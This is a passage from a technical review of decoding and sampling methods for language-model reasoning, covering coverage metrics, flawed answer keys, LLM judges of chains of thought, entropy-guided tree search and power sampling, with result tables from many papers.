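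A model can also reach the right number by mistake, even with greedy decoding. The GSM8K question on which 89% of samples failed asks how many of 10 karate classes a boy can miss. His parents paid $60 for the classes and won't sign him up again if they cost more than $10 per class attended. He must attend at least 6 to stay within that limit, so he can miss 4. With greedy decoding, the model instead divided $60 by 10 classes to get $6 per class, then subtracted the 6 dollars from the 10 classes to get 4. This answer is right only by coincidence, although Song and colleagues present it as a success for greedy decoding.

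Such accidents seem uncommon on easy problems. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought from Llama-3-8B-Instruct that led to the expected answer on GSM8K. The table groups them by how often the model's samples gave that answer.

| Share of samples with the expected answer | Chains of thought read | Valid | Invalid | Wrong answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
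| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Excluding the problem with the wrong answer key, 96 of the 102 reasoning paths checked were valid. But only 12 of these came from problems where the model rarely gave the right answer, and none came from the harder MATH problems. The check is therefore weak evidence about correct answers that appear once in thousands of samples, where guesses should make up a larger share.

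On competition problems, sound reasoning is much rarer. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human graders checked language models' solutions to 146 problems. The final answer was right for 117 of them, but the reasoning was sound for only 58. On 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 right answers and no sound solutions. These graders also marked incomplete reasoning as unsound, so not every failure was a guess. A model may have spotted a pattern but not proved it.

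Human grading is too slow for thousands of samples, so a newer measure called CoT-Pass@k uses a second language model as a judge. It counts a sample as correct only if the answer is right and the judge rates the reasoning as valid. Taşaltı and colleagues tested whether such judges detect mistakes. They took 720 correct solutions and made several altered copies of each. In one copy, they changed a number in the middle of the reasoning, and in another, they deleted the last quarter of the reasoning. They kept the final answer in both.

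The three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the solutions with one number changed. Deleting part of the reasoning also made little difference. Two of the judges rejected many more solutions when the final answer was wrong, but rejected fewer when the same wrong number also appeared throughout the reasoning. They were mostly checking whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. A human reader might dismiss one changed number as a slip, but a solution missing a quarter of its reasoning should have been easier to catch.

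Showing a weak judge model the reasoning can even make it less accurate. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B as a judge of answers to factual questions. Only 23.2% of the answers were right, but the model accepted 57.8% without the reasoning and more with it.

These weaknesses make CoT-Pass@k results hard to interpret. CoT-Pass@k averaged 19.7 points below ordinary coverage for an older generation of models, but only 4.1 points below it for current models. Current models may reason better, but the small gap is poor evidence of that, because a judge that mainly checks for agreement with the answer will approve most solutions with right answers, whatever their steps.

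Faulty answer keys and tests can make measured coverage too high or too low. Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave the expected answer at least once for all of the 128 GSM8K problems except the one with the wrong key. The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct sometimes gave that wrong answer and was marked correct. On CodeContests, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave different results for the same program.

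### What one greedy score says about capability

A greedy score is a fair estimate of what a user gets from one greedy run with the same prompt and token limit, but it is less informative about how reliably the model succeeds under sampling. In the karate example, the problem counts as solved in the greedy score, although sampling gives the right answer only 11% of the time.

The ranking of models can also depend on the decoding method. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical requests, Song and colleagues found that Qwen2-7B-Instruct beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 23.7% to 23.5% with greedy decoding but lost by 16.1% to 18.4% with sampling. For reasoning models that loop, a greedy score partly measures how often they get stuck, which is a weakness distinct from being unable to solve the problem.

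Joshi and colleagues argue that evaluating a model on one greedy output per question hides capabilities that other decoding methods would reveal. The coverage results support this, but only for users who can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with good tests can benefit from a model that succeeds once in 250 attempts, but someone who asks a medical question and reads only one answer can't.

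Safety tests need more attempts than other tests because an attacker can try again and usually knows when an attack has worked. If a model gives a harmful answer to a request 0.1% of the time, a greedy test will probably show a refusal, but an attacker who samples 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful one. The power law for jailbreaks means that the risk from many attempts depends heavily on how many requests have very low attack success rates. A few samples per request can't measure this.

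Repeated sampling to raise coverage is also only one way to use more computation when a model answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that increasing this computation by one order of magnitude has the same benefit as increasing pre-training computation by 0.7 orders of magnitude. By this rule, using 100 times as much computation per answer is equivalent to about 25 times as much pre-training. The essay warns against relying too much on such formulas, since the benefit varies by task.

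Longer reasoning also poses a problem for evaluators. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of model. The first stops improving at about the largest amount of computation it used per task in training, while the second keeps improving beyond it. If both were trained with chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens, raising the limit to a million tokens would not help the first but might let the second solve new problems.

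Tillman believes that AI companies began to master the second kind only within the past year, and perhaps only in some domains. If so, tests for dangerous capabilities become much harder to interpret, because a model that fails with one computation budget may succeed with an untested one. Outside testers usually don't know how much computation a company used per task in training, so they can't tell whether their own limit is above or below that amount.

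## Where along a chain of thought should a search branch?

Sampling can leave the greedy path at any token, while CoT-decoding leaves it only at the first. A search with limited compute might do better to branch at a few well-chosen positions further along. Branching everywhere is impractical, because drawing just two continuations from every token of a 1,000-token path would take about a million tokens. Branching is useful only where a different token would change the final answer, which is a minority of positions.

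### Token entropy

The cheapest clue to such a position is how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next token. Token entropy measures this:

H = −Σ p(w) · log p(w),

where the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary, p(w) is the probability of each, and log is the natural logarithm. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 0.69 if two tokens have half each. In the refund example at temperature 1, it is 0.96. Entropy belongs to a position in the text, so the same word can have high entropy in one place and low entropy in another.

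Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems at temperature 1. About half (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, so the top token had a probability of at least 99.8%. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a 60–40 split between two tokens.

The tokens with the highest average entropy were connectors and openers such as "however", "wait", "since" and "suppose", while those with the lowest were mostly word endings and fragments of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens because they often start different lines of reasoning.

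To test this idea, they changed the temperature separately for the top 20% of positions, the forking tokens, and for the rest. Lowering it did more harm at the forking tokens, which was almost inevitable because most other positions have hardly any randomness to remove. Raising it did more harm at the other positions and sometimes produced nonsense, but there are four times as many of these positions. More informatively, a moderate increase at the forking tokens alone improved the average AIME score. Variety at these tokens therefore helps, although the test doesn't show which of them decide the answer.

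### Measuring where the answer changes

Resampling is a more direct test. It cuts a path at some position, draws many continuations from there and counts how often each final answer appears. Repeating this at different positions shows where the likely answer changes.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for the positions along GPT-3.5's greedy path where the distribution of final answers changes suddenly. At each position, they forced every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten tokens, and drew 30 continuations from each. They weighted the resulting answers by the model's probabilities and used a statistical test to detect changes from one position to the next. Each path took about a million tokens and cost about $2, so they analysed only about 30 questions per task.

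| Task | Paths with at least one sudden change | Where changes were common |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | Start and end |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 43% | End |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% | Middle |
| AQuA (multiple-choice word problems) | 30% | Middle and end |
| GSM8K | 27% | Middle |
| Writing a story with a given ending | 7% | – |
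| Coin flips | 0% | – |

One HotpotQA question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At each of the first 33 tokens, the most common final answer among continuations was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The name Mia Sara then appeared in the greedy path, and almost every continuation after that ended with the wrong actress. By the end of the path, the model's confidence in the wrong answer was close to 100%, so the final confidence alone could not show that the correct answer had been more common earlier.

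A fork can also come just before the final answer. On a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote a formula for an acceleration that works out to 8.9 m/s², the correct option, but then gave the answer as 9.8. The token "9" had a probability of 54%, and "8", which began the correct path, was second with 29%. Some forks are hard to explain. On one GSM8K question, the most common answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by", although the bracket only introduced extra detail. Both answers were wrong, and the right one had been the most common at the start of the path.

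In most paths without a sudden change, the model favoured a single answer throughout. Such a path can still have useful branches, because a rare alternative token barely affects the average. Bigelow and colleagues therefore estimated how often sampling would avoid every token that shifts the answers strongly (by about 42 percentage points when only two answers are possible). Sampling would avoid all such tokens between 13% of the time on MMLU and 33% on AQuA, averaged within each dataset. The figure was only 20% even on coin flips, where no path had a sudden change.

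If a model reaches an answer half the time, an estimate of that rate from 30 continuations has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so two neighbouring positions can easily differ by 10 points by chance. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the variation is such noise, using two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 MMLU questions. They sampled 200 continuations per alternative, and 1,000 for two of the questions. As the number of continuations grew, the jitter shrank at almost exactly the rate expected from random sampling. The curves became smooth except at a few forks, which suggests that most individual tokens have little effect on the answer.

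That smoothness reduces the number of continuations the analysis needs. Bigelow and colleagues wrote a program that looks for sudden changes and pools results from neighbouring positions between those changes. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, pooling was as accurate as using 3.3 times as many continuations without it. At the largest forks, however, pooling was slightly worse than using the raw data. Checking too few positions also misses forks. When they checked every 16th token instead of every fourth, the average error near forks rose from 0.067 to 0.159, on a scale where 0 means two answer distributions match and 1 means they have nothing in common.

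### The chance of success rises and falls

For finding correct paths, the quantity that matters most is the chance that a continuation ends in the right answer. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call this the potential of the text so far. If V(c) is the potential of a text c, then

V(c) = Σ p(w) · V(cw),

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens w, and cw is the text with w added. The potential therefore stays the same on average when the model samples a token, so a rise after one token means a fall after another.

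The choice of position matters. Suppose the potential is 50%, and two equally likely tokens would change it to 90% and 10%. Sampling one continuation from each token gives at least one right answer 91% of the time, compared with 75% for two ordinary samples. If both tokens leave the potential at 50%, one continuation from each also gives 75%, so branching there has no advantage over ordinary sampling.

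Bachmann and colleagues prove that, among paths that end in the right answer, the potential never falls on average, because these paths take each token w with probability p(w) · V(cw) / V(c), which favours tokens that lead to success. The potential can still fall at times along a single successful path. They estimated the potential along successful paths on the 2024 AIME, using 128 continuations from each cut and leaving out problems that a model always solved.

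| Model | Steady rise | Sharp drop | Sharp rise | Late rise from near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 9.5% | 62% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 33% | 46% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning model) | 15% | 41% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | 36% | 18% | 36% | 0% |

Fewer than half of the successful paths improved steadily. Small dips may be noise, since the standard error with 128 continuations can reach about 4 percentage points, but sharp drops are not, and they usually came when the model tried an approach that led nowhere. On one problem, the potential of Qwen2.5-7B's path fell during such a detour, recovered when the model noticed that two unknowns were equal, and rose again when it found the root of a cubic equation. A search that abandoned every path with a low chance of success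 would lose some that would have recovered.

The steps that are hard for a model can differ from those a person would expect. On one problem, Qwen2.5-1.5B's potential changed little as it worked through the difficult part, but rose much more when it completed the easy part, which was finding one remaining number and adding it to another.

Late rises from near zero mostly came from guesses, where the model gave the right answer although its reasoning hadn't led to it. Branching at those rises would mostly produce more lucky guesses.

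Bachmann and colleagues also built paths piece by piece, trying several candidates for each piece and keeping the one with the highest potential. The potential of these paths rose almost steadily, so direct routes to the right answer existed. The method only works on problems whose answer is already known, because measuring the potential requires the answer.

### Early and late branches

A late branch uses fewer tokens because it reuses all the text before it, but it also keeps any mistakes in that text. Suppose a solution has two halves of 500 tokens each, and the model gets both halves right 10% of the time. In one case, the hard step comes first, so the model gets the first half right 20% of the time and the second 50%. In the other case, these rates are reversed. The table shows the chance of finding at least one correct solution with 20,000 tokens.

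| Use of 20,000 tokens | Hard step in first half | Hard step in second half |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate solutions | 88% | 88% |
| 10 first halves with 3 endings each | 85% | 94% |
| 1 first half with 39 endings | 20% | 50% |

Branching halfway through a chain of thought helps when the hard step is still to come. Starting every branch from the same first half is much worse, wherever the hard step comes, because a mistake in that half makes every branch fail.

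For the same reason, Wang and Zhou found branching later in a path less useful than branching at the first token. The exception was the question of whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year, where branching mid-path could still produce correct reasoning. This is probably because the greedy response "Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year" doesn't give its answer until the word "odd", so a path that branches just before that word can still state the year first. Wang and Zhou support both points with examples but give no success rates.

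Bachmann and colleagues found that weaker models could solve some problems they had never solved by themselves when given as little as the first 20% of a stronger model's chain of thought. The weaker models' difficulty on those problems was in finding the beginning of a correct path, so adding branches near the end of their own attempts would have helped little.

### Going back to the first dip in confidence

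GCoT-decoding, described earlier for its choice of first tokens, also looks for a point where the path may have gone wrong. Starting at the third token, it finds the first token whose probability is below 0.2 and lower than that of both neighbours. It then tries two candidates for the token before this dip and continues greedily from each. In one example, the greedy path gives an American football player's position as "defensive end", but branching at the second token, just before the first dip, leads to the correct answer, "linebacker".

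Luo and colleagues compared this rule with going back to a random position and to a late one, using Gemma-7B on SQuAD.

| Backtracking rule | Questions where it applied | Success rate when it applied | Responses containing the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52.7% |
| First dip in confidence | 28% | 36.5% | 54.6% |
| Random position | 100% | 18.1% | 52.0% |
| Late position | 100% | 20.4% | 51.8% |

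The success rate is the share of these questions on which backtracking corrected a wrong greedy answer. It was about twice as high for the first dip as for a random position, but this doesn't prove that the dip is the right place to branch. The rule only applies to questions where the model was unsure at some point, and greedy answers to those are probably wrong more often, which leaves more to correct. A fairer test would branch at random positions on the same 28% of questions.

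The overall gain is also small. Correcting 36.5% of the answers on 28% of the questions should add about 10 points, but the score rose by only 1.9. Random backtracking should have added 18 points, but it lowered the score by 0.7. Either backtracking also changed many right answers to wrong ones, or the program often found a right answer and then chose a different one.

### How an entropy-guided tree works

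A tree search can branch repeatedly instead of going back once. *Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single path and computes the entropy at each position. It samples one token as usual if the entropy is below a threshold, which is set so that 80% of positions fall under it.

If the entropy is above the threshold, the program makes a second check, because entropy can also be high at unimportant words such as "the". It takes the most probable token and finds the largest attention weight from that token to any earlier one. If this weight is also in the top 20%, the program stops sampling at that position and branches, continuing from each of the few most probable tokens.

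Every new path follows the same rules. The program extends the shallowest paths first. Once the tree has 20 paths, it stops branching and samples each one to the end. Wei and colleagues compared these paths with 20 independent samples. The table shows coverage for three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with independent samples first and the tree second.

| Test | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
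| MATH-500 | 80.6% → 83.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% | 82.4% → 84.6% |
| SciBench (university science) | 65.8% → 66.6% | 76.9% → 76.9% | 75.1% → 77.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.8% → 83.8% | 78.3% → 79.8% | 82.8% → 83.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% → 36.7% | 30.0% → 33.3% | 26.7% → 26.7% |

Across all seven tests, the tree had higher coverage in 15 of 21 comparisons and lower coverage in two. With the 7B model on MATH-500, 13 paths from the tree covered as many problems as 20 independent samples.

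Most of the gains are small. The largest, on AIME 2025, is four of the 30 problems. The GPQA results are weak evidence about reasoning, because each question has four options and 20 random guesses would include the right one more than 99% of the time. Higher coverage there mainly means more varied answers. Oddly, the 32B model covered fewer MATH-500 problems than the 14B model with either method. Something other than reasoning ability, such as how the program extracts the final answer, may be affecting these scores.

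The tree probably reaches its limit of 20 paths early. If 20% of positions pass each of the two checks independently, one position in 25 becomes a branching point. If each branching point doubles the number of paths, the tree reaches the limit after about 125 tokens. When Wei and colleagues raised the entropy threshold so that only the top 10% of positions passed, branching happened later and coverage fell. This is consistent with early branching being better, although the change also altered which tokens qualified. Branching equally often at random positions did considerably worse than branching at high-entropy positions.

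### Gains for the same computation

*Entropy-Tree* compares its tree with independent sampling at an equal number of answers. Twenty paths from a tree take fewer tokens than 20 independent samples because the paths share their beginnings, so the tree's advantage per token is larger than the table shows.

Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, compared trees with independent samples that used the same number of tokens. The trees were more likely to contain a right answer, even when their branching points were random or evenly spaced. Part of any tree's benefit therefore comes from reusing text, wherever the tree branches.

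Entropy can also save computation in a tree search. Step-by-step beam search tries several versions of every reasoning step and keeps those that a separate scoring model rates highest. In *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, Li, Callanan and colleagues (2025) branched only when a token's entropy rose above a threshold, going back to the first such token. With the same scoring model, their method beat beam search in 20 of 30 combinations of model and test and lost in eight. It was also 31% to 75% faster on the mathematics tests. It did much better than a single sample, but much of that gain may come from the scoring model, which was larger than most of the models it guided.

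*Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) increases the number of branches with the entropy, H. The number is the maximum width multiplied by H / log N, rounded down and never less than one, where N is the number of tokens under consideration. With a maximum width of five and a vocabulary of 100,000, a two-way branch requires an entropy of about 4.6 nats, equal to that of an even choice among 100 tokens. A top-k or top-p cutoff makes N much smaller and branching far more common.

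The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with at most 400 tokens per answer. Expansions are the branches that a search explored.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Expansions on GSM8K and MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.5% | 27.4% | – |
| Majority vote, five samples | 78.7% | 30.8% | – |
| Beam search, beam of three | 81.5% | 29.2% | 1,200 and 1,200 |
| Entropy-informed decoding | 80.5% | 32.8% | 598 and 840 |

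The entropy-guided search did about as well as beam search with half to two-thirds of the expansions. Its 2-point lead over the vote is within the margin of error on both tests. A vote over five full-length answers would use up to 2,000 tokens, so the search probably used less computation. But the varying number of branches makes the search harder to run efficiently on graphics chips, and having fewer expansions may not cut the running time by as much.

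Evans and colleagues designed their method to find more probable text, which is not necessarily more correct. They prove that, under certain assumptions, increasing the number of branches with the entropy finds more probable continuations than using a fixed number with the same amount of computation, but the proof doesn't cover accuracy. Searching for more probable text raised accuracy in these tests, but the searches were narrow and the answers were short.

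### High entropy can mark the wrong places

A model can be sure about the mathematics but unsure which word to use. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example in which entropy marks a fork between "company" and "company's", though the choice changes nothing important. The paper's method instead replaces a token with each of its likely alternatives, draws several continuations and checks whether the results differ. This handles synonyms correctly, but the extra continuations use up much of the computation that choosing positions by entropy was supposed to save.

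High-entropy tokens also tend to occur close together. A program that branches at the highest-entropy tokens can therefore use most of its budget trying variants of the same step in one short passage. Yu and colleagues tested branching at the start of the sentences with the highest average entropy instead. They compared five ways of choosing branching points under the same budget. The diversity score measures how much branches from the same point differ in meaning.

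| Branching points | At least one right answer | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% | 0.080 |
| Highest token entropy | 12.0% | 0.107 |
| Evenly spaced | 13.3% | 0.085 |
| Steps that receive the most attention | 14.7% | 0.087 |
| Highest sentence entropy | 17.3% | 0.105 |

Choosing branch points by token entropy gave the most varied branches but found fewer right answers than spacing the points evenly, which ignores the model's uncertainty. This is probably because the branches varied within a small part of the solution and shared everything before it, including any mistakes. Sentence entropy gave nearly as much variety and spread the branches across more of the solution.

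These differences may be due to chance. All five percentages are multiples of 1/150, so the test may have had only 150 trials. If so, sentence entropy led to six more right answers than even spacing, and even spacing led to two more than token entropy. As in *Entropy-Tree*, token entropy did better than random positions.

### The case against adding randomness where the model is unsure

High entropy could mean that several next steps are valid, or that the model doesn't know what to do. Trying more options makes sense in the first case, but in the second it may only produce more mistakes. *Entropy-Gated Branching* examines 50 entropy spikes, finds that 39 led to a flawed reasoning step, and takes this as a reason to branch at those points. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence and recommends choosing greedily where the model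 is least sure.

For their first argument, they feed a reference solution to the model one token at a time and record the rank it gives to each actual next token. When the top-ranked token of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has a probability above 80%, it matches the reference 90.7% of the time, and the second-ranked token matches 3.9% of the time. When the top-ranked token has a low probability, no single rank matches the reference often.

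This comparison can't show whether the model doesn't know how to continue at an uncertain position or is choosing among several good options. If ten words would all be good ways to start a sentence, the reference solution still uses only one, so each would match about 10% of the time.

Li and colleagues also found that paths with more low-probability tokens are wrong more often. But hard problems probably cause both the low-probability tokens and the errors, so this is weak evidence that sampling those tokens leads to wrong answers.

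A more convincing experiment limited sampling to positions where the top token's probability fell within a certain range and used greedy decoding everywhere else. Sampling only where the top token was least probable did not improve majority voting and hardly increased the number of different answers. The largest gains came from positions where the top token had a probability between 30% and 60%.

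This result is compatible with the evidence for forking tokens. When the top token has a probability of 60% or less, the entropy is at least 0.673, just above the threshold that Wang and colleagues used. By that definition, all the tokens in the range where sampling helped most are forking tokens. The disagreement is about the most uncertain positions, where the top token has a probability below 30% and the entropy is above 1.3.

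Li and colleagues proposed a rule called Greedy-Threshold, which always takes the top token at those positions. They combined it with several sampling methods, including entropy-dependent temperature, which does roughly the opposite by raising the temperature where the entropy is high. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for majority votes over 32 samples from instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, first without the rule and then with it.

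| Sampling method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 38.6% → 40.6% | 73.1% → 75.5% | 81.1% → 81.0% |
| Top-p | 43.6% → 44.9% | 75.9% → 77.7% | 80.8% → 81.2% |
| Entropy-dependent temperature | 46.8% → 46.9% | 78.9% → 78.8% | 80.9% → 81.0% |

The rule helped the two smaller models by 1 to 2 points with ordinary sampling and made almost no difference for the 3B model. On the two smaller models, entropy-dependent temperature did better than either of the other methods did with the rule. This is some evidence against the argument, although entropy-dependent temperature may have done better because it lowers the temperature where the model is confident.

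The rule helped a larger reasoning model more. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the share of correct samples rose from 56.1% to 59.9% on the 2025 AIME and from 48.7% to 55.2% on the 2024 AIME. Coverage with 32 samples also rose, from 92.2% to 94.4% on the 2025 problems (about two more successes over three runs of the 30 problems) and from 93.3% to 94.0% on the 2024 problems. If sampling at the most uncertain positions were often the only way to reach a correct path, removing the randomness there should have lowered coverage.

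The baseline in this test sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, so very unlikely tokens may explain much of the difference. When Li and colleagues dropped every token below 5% probability, the share of correct samples on the 2024 AIME rose to 54.9%, almost as much as with the greedy rule. On the 2025 AIME, that share stayed at 56.1%, but coverage rose to 95.6%.

The results are weaker evidence against tree search than against unrestricted sampling, because a tree keeps the most probable token as one branch and adds only the next few. This avoids the long tail of bad tokens. If a checker can recognise the right answer, a bad branch only wastes computation. With a majority vote, a bad branch may also add a vote for a wrong answer, so there is more reason to be cautious about branching at the most uncertain positions.

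## Does sampling likelier whole paths give more correct answers?

A program can also sample complete paths in a way that favours the likelier ones, instead of branching at chosen tokens. Karan and Du call this power sampling, and they used it to bring base models close to RL-trained ones on MATH-500. The benefit was smaller in later tests. Power sampling scored a few percentage points higher than low-temperature sampling on MATH-500, and it did no better than greedy decoding on the harder AIME problems.

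### How the power distribution differs from a low temperature

The power distribution raises the probability of every complete path x to a power α above 1 and rescales the results:

π(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α,

where the sum runs over all possible paths x′. If one path is twice as likely as another, it becomes 4 times as likely with a power of 2 and 16 times as likely with a power of 4, the value that worked best for Karan and Du.

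Sampling at temperature 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but one token at a time. A token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its continuations. Low-temperature sampling raises this sum to the power α, (Σ p)^α, while the power distribution raises each path's probability to α before adding, Σ p^α. The table shows the difference for the two-token model from earlier, which gives 0.40 to "ab" and 0.20 each to "ba", "bb" and "bc".

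| Method | Weight of "a" | Weight of "b" | Chance of starting with "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 0.40 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.60² = 0.36 | 31% |
| Power distribution, α = 2 | 0.40² = 0.16 | 3 × 0.20² = 0.12 | 57% |

With a power of 4, the chance of starting with "a" is 84% under the power distribution and 16% at the matching temperature of 0.25.

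The power distribution thus favours a token with one likely continuation over a token whose probability is split among many. Karan and Du calculate that if one token has a single continuation and another has N equally likely ones, the first gets more weight when its probability is more than 1/N^(1−1/α) times that of the second, where α is the power. With a power of 4 and 1,000 continuations, this threshold is about 1/178. This preference helps if the single continuation is right and the 1,000 are different mistakes, but does harm if the 1,000 are different wordings of a correct solution.

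### How the sampler works

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible paths, so a program can't draw from the power distribution directly. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only needs the ratio of two paths' probabilities. Their program works as follows:

1. It generates a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. It picks a random position anywhere in the text so far.
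3. It generates a new ending from that position to the end of the current block.
4. It replaces the old text with the new one with probability min(1, [p(new)/p(old)]^α · q(old)/q(new)), where q is the chance of generating each ending from the cut at temperature 0.25. Otherwise, it keeps the old text.
5. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block.

The ratio of the q values corrects for the endings that the low temperature proposes too often. In the two-token example with a power of 2, suppose the program always cuts at the start and samples at temperature 0.5. It proposes "ab" 31% of the time and each of the other sequences 23% of the time. A move from "ba" to "ab" has a ratio of 4 × 0.75 = 3, so the program always accepts it and accepts the reverse move one time in three. After many attempts, the program holds "ab" 57% of the time, as the power distribution requires.

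In theory, long texts need far more than ten attempts per block, but accuracy stopped rising at about ten. At the average MATH-500 answer length of 679 tokens, the sampler generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With a fixed block size, the number of tokens generated grows with the square of the answer's length, so an answer ten times as long takes about 100 times as many.

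### Results compared with reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared the sampler with models they trained on MATH problems using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Each method returned one answer per question.

| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, temperature 1 | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
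| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL-trained | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| RL-trained | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, temperature 1 | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
| Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
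| RL-trained | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

Without training or a checker, power sampling came within 4 points of reinforcement learning on MATH-500 for both Qwen models and beat it on HumanEval. But the low temperature alone accounted for 63% to 77% of the improvement over temperature 1 on MATH-500, depending on the model. Sharpening whole paths added another 3 to 8 points.

The comparison with reinforcement learning (RL) is weakest for Phi-3.5-mini, because RL training barely changed its MATH-500 score and lowered its HumanEval score. The RL-trained models are also at a disadvantage on programming tests such as HumanEval, because the RL training used only math problems.

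The HumanEval gains depend heavily on the starting scores. Karan and Du report the same temperature 1 scores for both Qwen models on HumanEval and GPQA, which may be a copying error. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured 64.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, almost twice the score Karan and Du report. Karan and Du's sampler raised this to 76.2% in the *Power-SMC* tests, a gain of 12 points, compared with 29 in the original paper. For Phi-3.5-mini, the gain was 11 points, compared with 52 in the original, and sampling at temperature 0.25 scored higher than power sampling.

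### Faster samplers

The original sampler is slow because each attempt has to wait for the one before it. Azizi and colleagues found that it took 16 to 28 times as long as ordinary sampling on MATH-500. Their alternative, Power-SMC, extends 64 paths in parallel at temperature 0.25 and gives each one a weight. At every step, the program multiplies a path's weight by

Σ p(w)^α,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens w. With a power of 4, this factor is about 0.96 if one token has a probability of 99%, and 0.125 if two tokens have 50% each. One evenly split choice therefore cuts a path's weight to an eighth, even if both options are correct.

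Every 64 tokens, the program checks whether a few paths hold most of the weight. If so, it copies the heavy paths, drops the light ones and resets the weights. At the end, it picks one path at random according to weight. Power-SMC was more accurate than the original sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, and the three exceptions were all on GPQA.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) instead generates a few continuations after each candidate token to estimate how likely its continuations are. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, keep the original accept-or-reject scheme but cut just before high-entropy tokens. They try five new endings at each cut and skip blocks in which every token has low entropy.

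| Sampler | MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Speed on this test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.8% | 18 times as long as ordinary sampling |
| *Scalable Power Sampling* | 75.8% | 2.5 to 3.5 times as long |
| Power-SMC | 76.1% | 1.5 times as long |
| Entropy-guided, cuts anywhere | 75.8% | 1.1 to 4.5 times as fast as the original |
| Entropy-guided, cuts only in the current block | 75.4% | 3.5 to 8.5 times as fast as the original |

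Guo and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 12.6 times, on HumanEval. The accuracy differences in the table are small. One point on MATH-500 is five problems, and the entropy-guided scores are the best of four settings. When Guo and colleagues repeated the test with eight random seeds, the small gain over the original sampler on MATH-500 remained, while the scores on HumanEval and GPQA were about equal.

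Cutting at high-entropy tokens helped most on GPQA, where accuracy was 38.4%, compared with 33.3% for random cuts in the same blocks. The difference was ten questions. It made little difference to accuracy on the other two tests.

Power-SMC also uses more computation than its running time suggests. It computes 64 paths, and the running time stays low only because a graphics chip can process them together. On a busy server, those paths would take capacity from other users. A majority vote over 64 samples would use about as much computation.

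### Tests on harder problems

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested the original sampler on newer base models and AIME problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They used the same power of 4 and allowed every method 8,192 tokens per answer. For power sampling and ordinary sampling, they averaged the results of each over eight runs. Ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95.

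| Test and model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
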